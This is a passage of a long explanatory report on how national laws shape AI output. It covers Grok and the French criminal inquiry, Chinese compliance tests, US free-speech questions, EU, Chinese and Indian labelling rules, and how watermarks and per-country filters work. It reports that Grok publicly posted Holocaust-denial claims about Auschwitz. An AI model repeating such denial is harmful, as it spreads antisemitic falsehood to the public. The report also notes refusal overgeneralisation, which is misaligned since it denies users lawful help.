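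Both states defend these laws as protection against antisemitism. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 1994 that Holocaust denial is a demonstrably false claim of fact, which freedom of opinion does not cover. France's Constitutional Council reasoned in 2016 that such denial itself incites racism and antisemitism.

Unlike the Thai rule, the German and French offences generally require some publicity. A denial that a chatbot shows to a single user is therefore unlikely to be a crime unless the user publishes it. Grok is more exposed than most chatbots because people can ask it a question in a thread on X, where it answers publicly. This may be why both Turkey and France acted against Grok rather than a competitor.

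The German offence also requires intent. A user who knowingly posts a model's denial as a true account of history commits the offence just as if they had written it themselves. To convict someone at the provider, prosecutors would have to show that this person at least accepted that the model would publish such claims.

Denial laws are also hard to build into a filter, because they forbid denying an atrocity but allow discussion of it. A history lesson has to describe what deniers claim in order to refute it, and German law exempts teaching and research for this reason. A filter that blocked every answer about Zyklon B, the poison used in the gas chambers, would block denial but also keep pupils from learning how the murders took place.

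### The French inquiry into Grok

On 17 November 2025, a user commenting on a post by a convicted French Holocaust denier asked Grok about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. Grok answered in French that the crematorium plans showed facilities "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus", Euronews (2025) reported. It also cited low cyanide residues as evidence against mass gassing, a standard argument of deniers. Two days later, Grok's post was still online and had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. DW reported that Grok later posted a correction, stating that its first post was wrong and had been deleted, and citing the evidence for the murders.

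The French government called the posts "manifestly illicit", referred them to the police and alerted the national digital regulator, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). Two rights groups, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH) and SOS Racisme, filed a criminal complaint. The LDH (2025) noted that Grok had earlier lent credibility to far-right falsehoods about the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015.

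Paris prosecutors had been investigating X since January 2025 over suspected manipulation of its algorithms. They added Grok's Holocaust denial to that investigation and, later, its sexual deepfakes. Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026. Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, did not appear for voluntary questioning on 20 April. The prosecutors said they aimed to ensure that X "complies with French law, insofar as it operates within the national territory" (Fortune, 2026).

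On 6 May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges. The suspected offences listed by the prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2026) include the denial of crimes against humanity "facilitated" by Grok. The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp and two xAI companies under formal investigation, which in France means they would be charged but not yet sent for trial. If they fail to answer a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

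The judges had apparently not taken that step against Musk by late August. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the prosecutor's office, was still calling for it in a book announced for 2 September. X has called the proceedings political.

No French court has yet decided whether a company or its managers can be guilty of a denial that a model wrote. The word "facilitated" does not identify the denier. The user only asked a question, and nobody at xAI chose the wording of Grok's answer. Prosecutors might argue that the managers knew about Grok's record and left the model running, but they would have to prove what each manager knew.

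Civil claims are easier because they do not always depend on intent. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false information in its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, even though no human wrote them. *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* (Navaroli, 2026) reports that the court described such text as the result of an algorithm and "not the expression of an acquired conviction".

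### Religion and LGBT content in Russia

Russia has banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" among minors since 2013 and among people of any age since December 2022. Information can count as propaganda if it aims to make such relationships attractive or to present them as socially equal to others. A company can face a fine of up to five million roubles, and the media regulator can have websites blocked. In 2023 the Supreme Court declared an undefined "international LGBT movement" extremist, so anyone a court considers a participant can face years in prison.

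The government justifies this as protecting children and what it calls traditional values. Russia also punishes public acts intended to insult the feelings of religious believers, with up to a year in prison in ordinary cases.

The propaganda ban does not mention AI, but its wording fits a chatbot better than that of an insult law, because it covers the spread of information and companies can be liable. A model that tells an anxious teenager that being gay is normal presents same-sex relationships as equal to others, which is close to the definition of the offence. A provider could argue that a private answer is not propaganda, but the regulator could reply that the provider gives much the same answer to everyone who asks.

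Foreign companies have adapted to the ban before. The language-learning app Duolingo removed references to same-sex relationships from its Russian version in 2024 after the regulator warned the company.

### Political conformity in China

China regulates the model as well as what people do with it. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They forbid output that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, damages the national image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. They also forbid terrorist content, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Their stated aims include national security, the public interest and the healthy development of the industry.

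The measures make the provider responsible as the producer of the content, whereas French judges now have to decide whether a provider is responsible in this way. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model (for instance by further training), and report the matter to the authorities. Other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law, set the penalties. The authorities can also suspend a service or have a non-compliant foreign one blocked.

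In China, services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Providers had filed 663 language models with the Cyberspace Administration of China by 1 December 2025, according to *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

The Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service, a technical document from February 2024, describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups, the first of which is violations of "core socialist values". The provider must prepare at least 2,000 test questions that cover every risk. It then draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

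Two further tests measure refusals. The provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In samples of at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system, history, culture and national heroes. A national standard replaced the document in November 2025 and kept this general approach.

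China's rules, unlike the others, limit refusals. The Thai, Turkish, German, French and Russian laws only forbid certain output, so a model can comply by declining to discuss the king or the Holocaust. A model that declined every question about the Communist Party would fail the Chinese test, because it has to answer many such questions without damaging the national image. Together, the Chinese rules push the model towards an approved account, though they do not dictate each sentence.

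Some demands for particular content are milder. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. The order covers only government purchases, so a company can ignore it and still sell the same model to the public, whereas the Chinese measures govern whether a company can offer its model to the public.

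### Is a model's output protected speech in the United States?

The First Amendment would rule out nearly all of these laws if a human wrote the text. Americans may insult their president, deny the Holocaust and praise or condemn any religion. The government may punish only a few narrow categories of speech: defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* applies these categories to chatbots. The amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so a provider may make its model refuse political jokes.

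Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers text that a model writes. They came closest in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, after her teenage son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive it, according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center.

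Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points to the words "at this stage", which left room for the court to answer differently later. The court never did, because the parties settled (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*).

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in 2025. It applied a fault standard that the Supreme Court had derived from the First Amendment, but it did not decide whether the amendment protects ChatGPT's text. *The Listener's First Amendment* argues that judges focus too much on finding a speaker. It attributes this to a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether algorithms built on language models reflect the editorial judgement that the amendment protects.

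Supporters of First Amendment protection for AI output prefer to base their case on the reader's rights. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on Supreme Court decisions that let Americans encounter ideas and judge them for themselves, and argues that a text's effect on the reader matters more than its origin. In one of these decisions, from 1965, the court struck down a law that required people to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The American readers had constitutional rights even though the foreign authors had no obvious ones.

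Opponents reply that not every string of words is speech. Navaroli describes a proposal by Stanford law graduates that something is speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. No one at a provider knows what a chatbot has just told a particular user, so the output would fail this test. A spam filter's decisions would also fail.

The reader-based argument is stronger against the kinds of law described here than against a lawsuit over a suicide, which concerns harm that a product may have done. A ban on insulting the president would target an opinion and keep it from readers, whether a person or a machine had written it. An American court would probably strike down such a ban even if it let a claim like Garcia's proceed, although no court has yet had to decide this.

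### Rules for election periods

South Korea bans realistic AI-made images, audio and video in election campaigning from 90 days before the vote, even if they are labelled. Anyone who makes or distributes them faces up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won. The ban does not cover text, so a chatbot may still write a campaign speech. Brazil's electoral court instead targeted politicians in 2024. A candidate who uses a deepfake in a campaign can lose the right to run, or lose the office if already elected. Both countries justify their rules on the grounds that campaigns move quickly and a convincing fake can influence voters before anyone disproves it.

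California's September 2024 law on election deepfakes banned the malicious distribution of materially deceptive election content, mainly in the 120 days before a vote, and allowed satire only with a prominent disclaimer. A federal judge suspended most of the law within weeks and struck it down in 2025, finding that it restricted speech by its content and went further than necessary. He also struck down a companion law, which made large platforms remove or label such material, because a federal statute shields platforms from liability for what users post.

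### The human-rights test

International law allows fewer restrictions on speech than most of these statutes impose, but more than the First Amendment permits. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, lets a state restrict expression only if the restriction meets three conditions. It must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to know what it forbids. It must aim to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work and the penalty is proportionate.

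Insult laws are hard to justify under the treaty. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors it, said in 2011 that states should not forbid criticism of institutions or impose harsher penalties because of who was insulted. Thailand imposes such penalties, with a maximum of fifteen years for insulting the king and two for libelling anyone else. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights, applying a similar test in a European treaty, found that Turkey had violated the rights of a man convicted over two Facebook posts about President Erdoğan. The court told Turkey to bring its insult law into line with that treaty, but Turkey continued to use the offence.

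The test also distinguishes between the two Turkish orders that targeted Grok's presence on X. Blocking the whole account is much harder to call necessary than blocking 50 named posts, because it removes every lawful answer as well as the text that a judge considered unlawful.

Both bodies have ruled against Russia over its LGBT rules. In 2012, the UN committee found that Russia had violated the rights of a woman fined under a regional ban for posters near a school. In 2017, the European court rejected the claim that such bans protect children and found that they reinforce prejudice. Russia left the European court's system in 2022 but still belongs to the UN treaty. China signed that treaty in 1998 but never ratified it, so the test does not bind it. China's ban on damaging the national image would probably fail the test, since the phrase is vague and a country's image is not on the list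 of permitted aims.

Laws against denying genocide are the hardest to classify under human rights law. In 1996 the UN Human Rights Committee accepted a French conviction for Holocaust denial because the statements could strengthen antisemitism, but in its 2011 guidance it rejected laws that punish opinions about historical facts. The European Court of Human Rights accepts convictions for Holocaust denial, but in 2015 it ruled against Switzerland for convicting a Turkish politician who denied that the killing of Armenians was genocide. Germany's law is easier to defend under this case law than France's because it requires a risk to the public peace and France's does not.

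Human rights treaties bind states, not AI companies. Under the UN's non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should look for ways to honour human rights when national law conflicts with them. The Oversight Board wants AI providers to publish the demands they receive from governments and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer, naming the country and the rule. Twitter did part of this in 2012 with its notices on withheld posts. If a chatbot just changes the subject, the user can't tell that a law was involved.

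## Where must AI output carry a label or watermark?

The laws described so far mostly forbid certain output. The European Union, China and India also require companies to add either a label that people can see or hear or a hidden mark that software can read to lawful output. A marking rule is easier to build into a model than a ban on insults or Holocaust denial, because the provider does not have to judge what the text means. The mark stays in a text or picture sent abroad, so the rule can affect people in countries that never adopted it.

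### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Faegre Drinker (2026) traces this grace period to the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that also banned sexual deepfakes.

Providers must put a machine-readable mark in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate or alter, and give people a way to check for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a mark nobody can detect does not comply. These non-binding guidelines exempt source code, very short outputs such as captions, messages that only machines read, grammar correction, translation and minor photo edits. Summaries need a mark, as do rewrites that change the style or meaning.

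Deployers, the people or companies that use an AI system professionally, must visibly label deepfakes, which here include realistic fakes of places and events as well as people. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. According to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the review must be substantive and include fact-checking, and any substantive AI edit after sign-off cancels the exception. Openly satirical or artistic works need only a less intrusive disclosure. Someone who posts a deepfake for purely personal reasons does not have to label it, although the provider's hidden mark should still be in the file.

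Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is less than half the maximum for breaking the act's bans.

The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to comply. The European Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

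The code generally requires images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs to carry both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Text copied out of a chat window cannot carry metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and only for passages longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words).

### China and India

China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025 and rely much more on visible labels. A provider must add one to output that could confuse the public, including chatbot text, cloned voices, face swaps and realistic scenes. Under a mandatory national standard, the height of the lettering on an image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side. An audio label can be spoken or can be a series of tones that spells "AI" in Morse code.

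The provider must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata that gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but do not require them.

Chinese platforms must check uploads for these labels. If the metadata identifies a file as AI-made, the platform must tell viewers. If the metadata contains no label but the uploader declares the content AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform itself finds traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI output. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

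Under the main exception, a provider may omit the visible label at a user's request if it has made the user responsible for labelling and keeps a record for at least six months. The measures set no fines of their own and leave punishment to other laws.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The amended rules cover audio and visual content that shows a person or event in a way that people are likely to take for genuine, but not text alone. A service that lets users make such content must label it prominently or, for audio, put a spoken disclosure at the start. The service must also embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible. An earlier draft would have required the label to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the government dropped that minimum.

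Large social networks in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answers with technical tools, and label the synthetic content. The rules exempt routine editing, documents and teaching materials made in good faith, and changes that improve accessibility, as long as they do not mislead.

A company that knowingly ignores these rules can lose the protection Indian law gives intermediaries from liability for their users' content. This is a serious threat to a social network, but it may matter less to the maker of an image model, which may never have had that protection for the model's output.

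The three systems differ most on text. A long chatbot essay needs a hidden mark in the EU and a visible label in China, while India's rules require neither. A realistic video of a politician needs some kind of mark in all three.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark uses the randomness in how a language model picks each word. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "grey" or "overcast" with little difference to the reader. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, uses a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

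A simplified version of that method has three steps:

1. The model gives each candidate word a probability, as it always does. Suppose that "grey" and "overcast" each get 50%.
2. A formula combines a secret key with the few preceding words and gives each candidate a 0 or a 1. Without the key, these numbers look like coin tosses.
3. The model draws two candidates according to its usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher number. If the numbers are equal, chance decides.

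If "grey" has a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" loses only when both draws produce "overcast", which happens a quarter of the time. The four possible cases are equally likely:

| Number for "grey" | Number for "overcast" | Chance that the model writes "grey" | Chance that the chosen word has a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
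| Average | | 50% | 62.5% |

The watermark therefore biases the choice of word at any one point in the text, but not overall. The numbers depend on the preceding words, so the key makes "grey" more likely in one sentence and "overcast" more likely in another. Google DeepMind's full method repeats the contest over many rounds with fresh numbers, which strengthens the signal.

A detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It recalculates the number for each word and counts how many are 1. In a text with 400 such choices, unmarked writing should score about 200, give or take 10, while marked writing should score about 250. Unmarked writing would reach 250 by chance only about once in three million texts. Short passages give unreliable results. With 16 choices, the expected scores are 8 for unmarked writing and 10 for marked writing, and unmarked writing reaches 10 or more about 23%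 of the time.

Watermarks are weaker in factual passages and computer code, where the model has less choice about the next word. If it draws two candidates to follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", both will be "Mathematica", so the chosen word gives no evidence of the watermark's key.

A text watermark usually remains detectable after light editing, but a complete rewrite removes it. Changing one word also disrupts detection in the next few, because the numbers used to check them depend on that word. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out. Article 50 of the EU AI Act covers open-source systems, but the guidelines exempt a model that someone else still has to build into a system.

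### Signed metadata

An image file can carry a separate note about its origin. When Claude makes a PNG or JPEG, it attaches a note called a content credential, which records that Claude made or processed the file. The note uses C2PA, an open format that camera makers and photo editors also use. Anthropic signs it with a private cryptographic key, and anyone can verify the signature with public information. If somebody alters the signed contents, the check fails.

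A valid signature is much more conclusive than the probability from a text watermark, and the public can check it without learning a secret. But the signed credential is easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't include it and re-saving the file can delete it. A watermark in the pixels can survive both, so the EU code normally requires a credential and a watermark together. For image files, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* mentions only the credential.

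### Why Claude's watermark applies outside Europe

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text, citing the AI Act. The watermark applies wherever the company offers Claude, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By early December, Anthropic had extended it to models as old as Claude Opus 3. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model selects words.

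The EU's AI Act does not require Anthropic to mark a text that an American writes for other Americans, so the Euronews headline *EU rules force Anthropic to expose AI writing worldwide* (2026) overstates the law's role. Anthropic said it was starting with worldwide marking because it did not yet have a "durable way to scope it by region", and that it would continue to evaluate other approaches.

In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, an article for the technology blog Techdirt, Mike Masnick (2026) criticised both the law and the way Anthropic applied it. He had "a little difficulty believing" the company's explanation, because websites commonly use geofencing to deal with local rules. He argued that a company that can watermark text can also manage basic geoblocking.

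Anthropic could probably switch the watermark off for requests from American addresses, since it is applied only when the model picks each word. But a user's address does not show where people will read the text. A consultant in Chicago may use Claude to write a report for a client in Munich. According to the European Commission, the AI Act covers a provider outside the EU if people use its system's output in the EU. The Commission's guidelines make an allowance for incidental or unforeseeable use there, but only for systems that the provider does not offer in the EU, and Anthropic offers Claude there.

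Anthropic did not give these reasons, but they explain why a location-based block might work for a while and still not be "durable".

### Objections to the watermark

Many users were angry, and one prediction gave TechRadar's article its title, *I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers*. Some people feared that the watermark would make Claude choose worse words. Anthropic replied that its internal tests had found no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also cited a Google DeepMind experiment that watermarked some of Gemini's answers and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) also reports that experts reject the claim that watermarking lowers quality. The tests by Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked for differences across many answers, so they cannot rule out an occasional poor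 word choice.

Masnick worried more about false accusations than about word choice, and he had no sympathy for people who wanted to cheat undetected. He argued that a watermark reduces every use of AI to a yes or no, although asking a model to check a draft is very different from asking it to write one. People hostile to AI could then use the detector against anyone who had used AI reasonably.

The EU AI Act treats visible labels and hidden watermarks as separate duties. Its editorial exception lets a publisher run a fully AI-written article without a visible label, but the hidden mark remains. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, mixes these duties in complaining that Claude's watermark covers text the model only proofread, which the act exempts, while publishers can leave AI-written articles unlabelled. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the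 mark may also be too faint to detect, because nearly all the words are still the writer's own.

Translation is a better example for the critics. The EU guidelines exempt it, but Claude's translations are fully marked because Claude chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in Turkish and has Claude translate it into English would hand in a strongly watermarked text. Anthropic concedes that the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. To leave translations unmarked, Anthropic would have to classify each request, and a mistake could leave legally covered text unmarked. Masnick himself acknowledged that separating the kinds of text would be complicated.

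In early December, the detector was open only to selected groups, such as regulators, journalists, researchers, educational organisations and certain businesses. This protects writers from accusations by strangers, but educational organisations have a reason to look for cheating. Anthropic plans to widen access.

Other critics want the public to have the detector sooner. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early watermark of this kind in 2022 and once worked at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*). The EU code lets companies restrict detectors for chat text to verified experts because the results can mislead, but it treats this as a temporary exception.

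Masnick also argued that the law addresses a threat that never really materialised, since people have recognised most deepfakes as fake. That argument concerns deception, but sexual deepfakes harm their victims even when everybody knows they are fake. A watermark does little to prevent that harm.

### Google's practice

Google was using its own watermark, SynthID, on Gemini's text before Article 50 applied. SynthID also marks photos, audio and video, according to the United Nations University. Masnick noticed that people were upset with Anthropic even though Google already seemed to be doing much the same. People may have reacted differently because Anthropic announced a change to a product they already used and cited a foreign law as the reason.

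Anthropic's detector cannot identify Gemini's text because each company has its own key, even though their watermarking methods are related. So a teacher or an editor may have to try several detectors. The EU code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal that shows which detector to use.

### When one worldwide mark is cheaper

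In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the spread of EU rules through companies' own decisions the "Brussels effect". It occurs when a company cannot afford to leave the European market and finds it cheaper to sell one product everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe. Claude's watermark is a good example. Anthropic says the mark adds no tokens and has a negligible effect on speed, so using it outside Europe takes little extra computing. Confining it to Europe would mean running and testing two versions, and some text could still go unmarked where the law requires a mark, which could lead to a fine based on worldwide turnover.

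Separate watermarks for different countries would also interfere with one another, because each would have to use the same word choices, such as "grey" or "overcast". Adding a second watermark would normally weaken the first or distort the text.

Metadata is easier to reuse across countries, because a single credential can hold the fields that several of them require. California's AI transparency rules took effect in the same week as Article 50 of the EU AI Act, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. They require hidden disclosures in images, video and audio but not in text. One signed credential can therefore help a provider comply in California, the EU and India, as long as no law forbids information that another requires.

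A provider has good reason to show India's visible labels only in India. Many customers would object to a caption across every picture or a spoken warning before every recording, and few would accept one that only a foreign law required. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so they have no need to put the labels China requires on their output elsewhere.

If many customers outside Europe left Claude because of a hidden watermark, Anthropic would also have more reason to find a way to limit it by region. But other major developers have signed the same code, and a customer who moves to Gemini will find a watermark there too.

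## How do providers change a model's behaviour by country?

To limit Claude's watermark to Europe, Anthropic would have to determine which requests fall under European rules and watermark only the responses to those requests. Providers already handle other rules this way. They can apply a national rule at any of several stages between receiving a request and returning the response.

Suppose a Dutch tourist in a Bangkok hotel asks a chatbot for a poem mocking the king of Thailand. In the Netherlands she would almost certainly be breaking no law, but in Thailand she risks prison if she sends the poem to a friend. A provider that wants to obey Thai law only in Thailand has to detect that she is there and block the poem.

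### Working out where the user is

Most providers first look up the user's IP address in a commercial database that matches addresses to places. If a tourist in Thailand used her hotel's Wi-Fi, the lookup would correctly place her there. If she switched to mobile data on her Dutch phone, it would probably place her in the Netherlands, because mobile networks commonly route a roaming customer's traffic through the home country.

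The provider may also know where she opened her account, the billing address of her payment card and the country of her app store. These are harder to change than an IP address, but they show where a person lives or pays, which here is the Netherlands. Her phone's location service could show where she is, if she gave the app permission to use it.

Providers can combine the country of a user's account with other information about the user's location. When Google let Gemini use personal information to create images, it offered the feature to eligible users in the United States. Engadget's *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation* interpreted "eligible" as meaning adults whose personal accounts were created in the country. The link between Gemini and Google Photos was unavailable in Texas and Illinois, so Google also needed some way to tell which state a user was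 in.

The right signal of a user's location depends on the law. Thailand's insult law applies to what people do in Thailand, so a tourist's billing address is irrelevant. Signals from the user's device are not enough to comply with the Dutch order against Grok, because the order also protects residents of the Netherlands from users abroad.

IP databases are good at identifying a user's country. MaxMind estimates in *Geolocation accuracy* that its databases place users in the right country 99.8% of the time, but the company sells them. It also warns that if someone uses a virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through another computer, the database may locate that computer instead of the person.

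Databases that locate internet addresses are difficult to check independently because researchers rarely know where an address really is. One method measures how long a signal takes to travel between an address and a device in a known place, since a very short delay rules out a distant location. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) applied this method to four databases, using six months of data. IPinfo agreed with the measurements most often, beating the runner-up by 5.4 percentage points for older-style addresses (IPv4) and 11.5 points for newer ones (IPv6). Marques and Gasser both work for IPinfo. Agreement is also only a proxy for accuracy, because a wrong location can still be consistent with the measured delay.

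A second study, *Lost in the Prefix* (2026), tested four databases on 37,302 observations with known locations in 175 countries, some of them from a UNICEF project that measures internet connections in schools. The databases were less accurate on mobile networks and in the Global South, partly because networks there often announce addresses in large blocks whose users can be spread over a wide area. An error of 200 kilometres usually still places the user in the right country, so these results matter most near borders and for rules that apply to a single US state.

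These signals are little help if the hotel runs its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, because the request then comes from the hotel's software. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a model used this way cannot tell whether there is an end user other than the developer.

A provider may apply its rules to the location of a server, and it can get that location wrong. In *400 "User location is not supported for the API use"*, a post on a Google Cloud forum, a developer complained that Google had started rejecting every request from a server in Finland because of its location, although Finland was on Google's list of supported countries. The developer's requests from a local machine still worked.

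### Switching a product or function off

Once a provider has decided which country a user is in, the simplest measure is to block the whole product. OpenAI did this in Italy in the spring of 2023, when it disabled ChatGPT after the privacy regulator objected. It restored the service about four weeks later.

A provider can make the same model available in a country through one product but not another. Google lists the countries where developers can use Gemini through its AI Studio, and it directs developers in other countries to its cloud service.

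More often, providers switch off a single function. In July 2026, Google added its video model Gemini Omni to Google Vids, a program for making and editing videos. According to Google's *Generate higher quality AI video clips and edit any video* (2026), the ability to edit videos not generated by AI was unavailable in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Texas and Illinois.

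This block is easy to build, but it also stops legal edits. Google advertised the function with harmless examples, such as correcting colours and removing the noise of a siren. Someone in Paris could not use it to remove siren noise from her own holiday video, even though no European law forbids that. Google loses some business this way, but it avoids having to judge whether each uploaded video shows a real person who has consented to the edit.

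The same model has different limits for outside developers. Google's *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash* bars developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from editing uploaded videos and from uploading and editing images of minors. They may still edit videos that the model has made. The document does not mention Texas or Illinois.

Google gives no reason for these limits in either document. It confirmed that Ask Photos, an AI search tool for Google Photos, was unavailable in Texas and Illinois, but did not explain why. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* reports that the Houston Chronicle suspected a connection with two settlements over biometric data, including one in Texas that cost Google $1.4 billion. Ask Photos requires a setting that uses facial recognition to group pictures of the same person.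 If the newspaper was right, a law about collecting data led Google to limit what its AI could do for users in those states.

Users usually notice when a function is missing, but they may not learn why. In *Any chance Veo2 lifting restrictions on using human images?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user in Spain quoted an error message about an older video model: "Images containing humans are not permitted for video generation in your country." The user could at least see from the message that the limit was national, and asked which countries allowed such images.

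The tourist in Bangkok would pass this stage, since few providers would withdraw a chatbot from Thailand to prevent one kind of poem.

### Choosing a model and giving it instructions

The provider can also send requests from Thailand to a different model. Rerouting them takes little work, but the provider has to test and run a second model, and users may get worse answers to questions unrelated to the king. Users may not notice the switch unless the product displays the model's name.

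Changing a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's request, is cheaper than using a different model for each country. For Thai users, the provider could add a sentence telling the model not to write insults to the royal family. It can edit or remove that sentence in minutes.

This works only if the model gives the instruction priority over the user's request. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions. The fixed "root" rules in the *Model Spec* come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. A national rule in OpenAI's own system message would therefore outrank both the hotel's instructions and the tourist's request, but could not override a root rule.

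A system prompt can make distinctions that a simple switch cannot, such as allowing a neutral history of the Thai monarchy. But the model has to interpret the instruction each time, and it may refuse the history anyway. The instruction is also hard for outsiders to see. OpenAI notes that even developers who build on its models may not know that a system message exists or what is in it.

### Filtering requests and outputs

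A filter is a separate program, so it can stop a request or an output even if the model would have complied. An input filter would check the tourist's request before it reaches the model. An output filter would check the finished poem, which helps if her request was worded too innocently for the input filter to catch.

Google uses both kinds of filter with Gemini Omni and says that they "vary by region". For a video model, blocking a request early avoids generating a video that nobody will see. Output filters pose a different problem for text because chatbots usually display an answer while still writing it. The provider must either hold the words back until the filter has checked them or delete an answer that the user has already begun to read.

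Google applies some of its regional limits through settings. A reply in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, a thread on Google's forum, quoted the options for generating people with Google's Veo video models. In the EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, the only option for Veo 3 and 3.1 was to allow adults. For Veo 2, the default in those regions was to allow no people.

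A filter costs more than a system prompt because the provider has to build and test it for each law and run it on every request. But the provider can measure how often a filter fails, adjust its strictness for one country and switch it off without changing the model. A filter can also trigger a fixed notice that names the law, whereas a notice the model writes may be wrong.

### Training a version for one country

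The deepest change is to train the model differently for one country. Training a new model from scratch would cost far too much, so providers use post-training, which adjusts an existing one. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that OpenAI takes this approach and can use it to improve a model's command of a local dialect by using samples of the language that the model has already seen.

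Post-training suits traits that affect every answer, such as dialect and tone, but it is a poor way to enforce a narrow prohibition because the provider cannot be sure what else the model has learned. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can never cover every situation and that a model may apply what it learned to new situations in ways OpenAI did not intend. For example, a model trained to decline requests for poems about the Thai king might also decline requests for poems about the Dutch king.

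The user sees only the answer. A cautious reply to the tourist might reflect Thai law, a general rule against insults or how the model interpreted her request, and even the provider might struggle to tell which. The provider can easily reverse the change if it has kept the earlier version of the model, but removing one learned behaviour while keeping the rest may take more training.

The table gives rough ratings for each stage.

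| Stage | Cost | Precision | What the user sees | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking location | Low | High for countries, lower for US states | Usually nothing | Easy |
| Switching off a product or function | Cheap to build, but loses business | Low, because it also stops lawful uses | A missing function, sometimes with a notice | Easy |
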